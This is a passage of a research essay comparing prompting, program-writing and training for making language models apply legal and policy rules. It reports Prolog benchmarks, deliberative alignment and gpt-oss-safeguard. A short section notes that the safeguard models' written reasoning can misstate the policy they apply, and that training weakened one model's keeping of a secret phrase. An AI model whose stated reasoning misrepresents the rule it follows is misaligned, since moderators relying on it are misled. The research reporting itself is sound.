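This selection favors direct answers, because a case could enter the subset because a program failed, but not because a direct answer did. The bias is worst for o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose failures helped determine which cases were included. However, four of the five models that played no part in the selection also did better on the yes-or-no tax questions when answering directly. An earlier filter favors programs, since the full set contains only tasks for which a model had written a Prolog program with the right answer. It therefore leaves out cases that may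 be unsuited to Prolog.

The subsets are small, so the margins of error are wide. On tax questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5's 95 percent intervals are 53 to 86 for its direct score of 70.0 and 14 to 46 for its score of 28.7. For o3 on baggage, the intervals are 26 to 49 and 84 to 96. The intervals don't overlap in either case, so both differences are probably real. On immigration, o3's three scores are within about 4 points of each other and each has a margin of error of almost 20 points, so they are too close to establish which method is better.

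Housing has a different problem. All eight general-purpose models scored below 50 with every method. Dou and colleagues report that when three of the strongest models failed a housing case in every attempt, they had used the wrong rule more than 93 percent of the time. Some of the questions may also be unclear. One asks whether eviction cases in Michigan are first heard in municipal court. Under the statutes, such a case can properly start in a municipal court in districts where the district court isn't operating. The official answer is "yes", but a careful reader might say "only in some places".

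### Training a model to write the programs

Dou and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-32B on tasks outside the hard subset. They did so in three stages:

1. **Imitation.** The model learned to write the reference program for each set of rules and facts.
2. **Preference training.** For each task, the model saw the reference program and one that the untrained model had written, and learned to make the reference more likely relative to the other.
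3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model wrote five programs for each task, and a solver ran them. A program earned a reward of 1 if it printed the right answer.

The next table shows whether combining this training with examples in the prompt works better than using either alone. The scores are for the hard subset, and "trained" means after all three stages of training.

| Rules | Prolog, untrained | Untrained, with examples | Trained, no examples | Trained, with examples | Direct, untrained | Direct, trained |
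|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax amounts | 0.7 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 6.5 |
| Baggage | 0.0 | 15.9 | 0.0 | 60.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Tax, yes or no | 18.2 | 29.1 | 46.4 | 54.0 | 62.8 | 59.2 |
| Immigration | 42.8 | 10.3 | 48.4 | 46.4 | 36.1 | 54.2 |
| Housing | 30.9 | 35.1 | 42.3 | 43.0 | 24.3 | 28.5 |

On baggage, training and examples worked far better together than their separate effects would suggest. Training alone left the score at zero, examples alone raised it to 15.9 percent, and the two together raised it to 60.4 percent. Strangely, a model trained on such programs could not write a correct one without examples. Perhaps the examples supplied a detail that the prompt left out, such as the exact output format.

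The other rules don't show the same pattern. On yes-or-no tax questions, the gains from training and examples partly overlapped. On housing, examples added almost nothing after training. The trained model's best Prolog score on the tax questions was 54.0, still below the 62.8 that the untrained model reached by answering directly. The choice of hard cases may account for some of the gap.

Imitation produced most of the gain on baggage, raising the score with examples from 15.9 to 53.5 percent. Preference training raised it to 58.0 and reinforcement learning to 60.4, but each score has a margin of error of about 11 points, so these gains may be due to chance. Reinforcement learning seemed to help more on the yes-or-no tax questions, where the score rose from 29.1 to 41.6 with imitation, 43.1 with preference training and 54.0 with reinforcement learning.

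Dou and colleagues call the gains limited because they were uneven and depended on the prompt, and because exact calculation remained almost unsolved. Every version of Qwen got less than 10 percent of the hard tax amounts right.

Two details of the reinforcement learning may have contributed to this. A program that failed to run could receive a reward of up to 0.2 for having the right building blocks, while one that ran but printed a wrong amount received nothing. For example, if the generated and reference programs used 12 predicates (named properties or relations) between them and shared 8, a program that crashed would score 8/12 × 0.2, or 0.13. The training also cut off responses at 1,024 tokens, while the reference programs for hard tax amounts average 1,236. But the limit can't be the main cause, because training by imitation allowed much longer texts and led to equally low scores on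 tax amounts.

Other work on legal training reports more positive results. *An Explicit Syllogistic Legal Reasoning Framework for Large Language Models* (2025) rewards a model for stating a legal rule, the relevant facts and the conclusion. It reports that fine-tuning methods beat prompting methods on both of its legal datasets. *LegalDrill* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) improved small models' performance on several legal tests by training them on reasoning that a stronger model had written and revised.

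Training on one area of law can also improve performance in another. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) describes models that judge legal answers, trained mainly on criminal law from Victoria, Australia. One model improved by 16.2 points on questions about US housing statutes but by only 4.3 on questions from the US bar exam. The housing questions require a yes or no based on a given statute, while the bar questions involve more complicated scenarios and competing conclusions.

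### Training on reasoning that a prompt produced

OpenAI combined prompting and training in another way, by using a prompt to produce the training material. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) explains how the company taught its safety policies to o1 and related models:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety examples.
2. Put the relevant safety policy in the prompt and have the model reason about a request and answer it. A second model, which also has the policy, filters the results.
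3. Delete the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the requests, the reasoning and the answers.
4. Continue with reinforcement learning, using the second model's judgement as the reward.

In the earlier notation, where s is the policy, the second step samples reasoning and answers from p(r, a | x, s), and the third step raises p(r, a | x). The second expression omits the policy, so the model has to supply the relevant parts from its weights. If an airline did this with its tariff, the model would learn to write "gold passengers are exempt from this fee" without the tariff in the prompt.

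In an example from OpenAI, a user asks, in a simple letter-substitution code, for a payment method that the police can't trace. The model decodes the request, recalls that the policy forbids help with breaking the law, and refuses. Nobody had to write the reasoning for such examples by hand, so the training avoided an expense that Wei and colleagues had expected to make it impractical.

When OpenAI published the method in December 2024, it reported that o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at refusing harmful requests, while refusing fewer harmless ones. It also reported strong results on kinds of safety problems the training had not covered. But o1 differed from the other models in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much the method contributed. Many safety decisions are also more like the workplace cases than a tax return, because the hard part is judging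 whether a request falls under a rule.

The method has since become common. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) describes the current approach for reasoning models as fine-tuning on safe reasoning followed by reinforcement learning.

In 2026 Anthropic tested an extra stage that teaches a model its specification, a description of how it should behave, before fine-tuning. On one set of tests, Qwen2.5-32B misbehaved 68 percent of the time at first, 48 percent after training based on OpenAI's imitation stage, and 5 percent after the extra stage and fine-tuning. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 54, 14 and 7 percent. Anthropic's comparison left out OpenAI's reinforcement learning stage, so it doesn't show that the new method beats full deliberative alignment.

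### A model trained to read policies

A model can also learn to apply whatever policy is in its prompt. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open models that do this. A game forum, for example, can give them its own rule on posts about cheating, and they reason about each post to decide whether it breaks the rule.

The models follow an approach that OpenAI developed for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI trained the tool by reinforcement learning on cases that human experts had labelled under a policy, and rewarded it for reaching the same judgements as the experts. This is close to the combination the Hitachi group had in mind, except that the training uses real policies instead of the invented ones in a deduction corpus.

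OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the models with the versions they started from. All the models received several policies at once, and an answer counted only if it was right for every policy:

| Model | Right on every policy (%) |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1 |
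| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2 |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2 |

Training added 13.8 points to the larger model and 11.5 to the smaller one. The original models could also reason and had the policies in their prompts, so these gains are good evidence that training can improve on prompting alone. After training, the smaller model matched gpt-5-thinking, a far stronger general model. The scores are near 50 percent on a strict measure. A model that independently judged each of five policies correctly 86 percent of the time would get all five right only 47 percent of the time.

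The gains were smaller on two public datasets, where the larger model improved by 2.5 and 2.6 points. OpenAI doesn't report whether the policies in its internal test were new to the trained models, so the test may partly reflect familiarity with them. The training also made the larger model worse at withholding a phrase that its instructions told it not to reveal. In one version of that test, its success rate fell from 91 to 81 percent.

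OpenAI warns that the models' written reasoning can misstate the policy they are applying. A moderator therefore has to check any rule the model quotes against the actual policy, just as Ben would have to check any fee it quotes against the tariff.

### When the rules change

Suppose the airline lowers its weight limit from 23 kg to 20 kg. If the model reads the tariff in its prompt, someone only has to edit a number. If it learned the tariff in training, the airline has to retrain it, and until then a 22 kg bag will travel free. Putting the new tariff in the prompt might not fully solve the problem, because the model could still use the limit it learned, much as models fall back on common beliefs when judging syllogisms.

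OpenAI uses both training and prompting. When it released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025, it still trained its main reasoning models directly on its safety policies, while Safety Reasoner checked outputs against a policy in the prompt. OpenAI can update that policy faster than it could retrain a classifier (a model that only sorts content into categories). But the extra reasoning takes a lot of computing power, as much as 16 percent of the total in some launches. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard. Training a model on a policy may therefore be worthwhile if the policy is stable and the volume of content is high.

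Besides being trained into the model or put in the prompt, rules can be written as a program. In tests by Nair and colleagues, a baggage case took about 11,700 tokens with the whole policy in the prompt and 1,200 with the policy as a program. But for the short workplace policy, the program took about twice as many tokens as the prompt.

Someone has to revise and check the program whenever the rules change. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, automated much of this work for tax forms. A language model translates each form into a program, and the system finds and repairs mistakes by comparing the program's output, cell by cell, with tax returns prepared using human-written software. The finished programs were correct on all 51 returns kept for testing, while the best language model working alone reached 66 percent. The method needs reliable returns for comparison, which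 may not exist when a rule is new.

New rules can also change in ways that the text doesn't show. Dou and colleagues express a decision at time t as

Dₜ = Eₜ(F, Rₜ)

where F is the facts, Rₜ is the rules in force and Eₜ is the way officials apply those rules to facts. They used only immigration decisions from 2022 to 2025 so that both would stay roughly constant. Editing a prompt updates Rₜ but not Eₜ. If check-in agents start treating boot bags with helmets in them as ordinary luggage, a model with the latest tariff will still get those cases wrong until it sees some recent decisions.

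### From generated deductions to real rules

None of this shows whether training on invented deductions helps with real law, because Dou and colleagues trained on the same kinds of tasks as they tested, and OpenAI trained on real policies. Testing the 2023 proposal would require training a model on invented deductions, such as ones about running hamburgers, and then having it apply a statute it has never seen.

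Liu, Li and Zheng (2025), in *RuleReasoner*, come fairly close. They trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on 32,000 problems from eight reasoning tasks, including ProofWriter, PrOntoQA and FOLIO. The training keeps track of recent rewards and draws more problems from tasks the model does badly on. With their settings, a task with an average reward of 0.4 gets about 2.6 times the weight of one with 0.9. These are the average percentages of correct answers:

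| Training | Eight training tasks | Three other tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.4 | 34.2 |
| Imitation | 81.9 | 66.6 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 75.0 | 75.8 |
| RuleReasoner | 84.0 | 81.7 |

Training by imitation came within about 2 points of RuleReasoner on the training tasks but was 15 points behind on the other tests. Wang and colleagues and Kabra and colleagues also found that training with rewards transferred better than imitation. The original model's starting score is low partly because it had not been trained to follow instructions.

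The three other tests, BBH, BBEH and ProverQA, do not involve statutes or company policies. One BBH example, about the order of three birds on a branch, looks much like the ordering puzzles in the training tasks. RuleReasoner was weakest on AR-LSAT, a set of puzzles from the US law school admission test that require applying several stated rules at once. It scored 46.8 percent despite training on such puzzles, while OpenAI's o1 scored 98.0 percent with only a prompt. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their data may not cover all the formats and complexity of real rules.

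The other recent studies also stop short of testing real rules. In *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026), a model trained on generated proofs still produced checkable reasoning on 51 human-written FOLIO problems, even in steps that used rules absent from its training. Kabra and colleagues moved from fictional families to real questions, but these ask for facts about people and places. Additional Logic Training and ScaleLogic had broader aims, and their gains on mathematics, science and general reasoning don't show how well a model would apply a tariff.

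No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to isolate how training on generated deductions affects a model's use of legal or policy rules. Such a test would compare a model with a copy trained on a deduction corpus, giving both the same step-by-step prompts and the same statutes, with some of the rules changed to unfamiliar ones.
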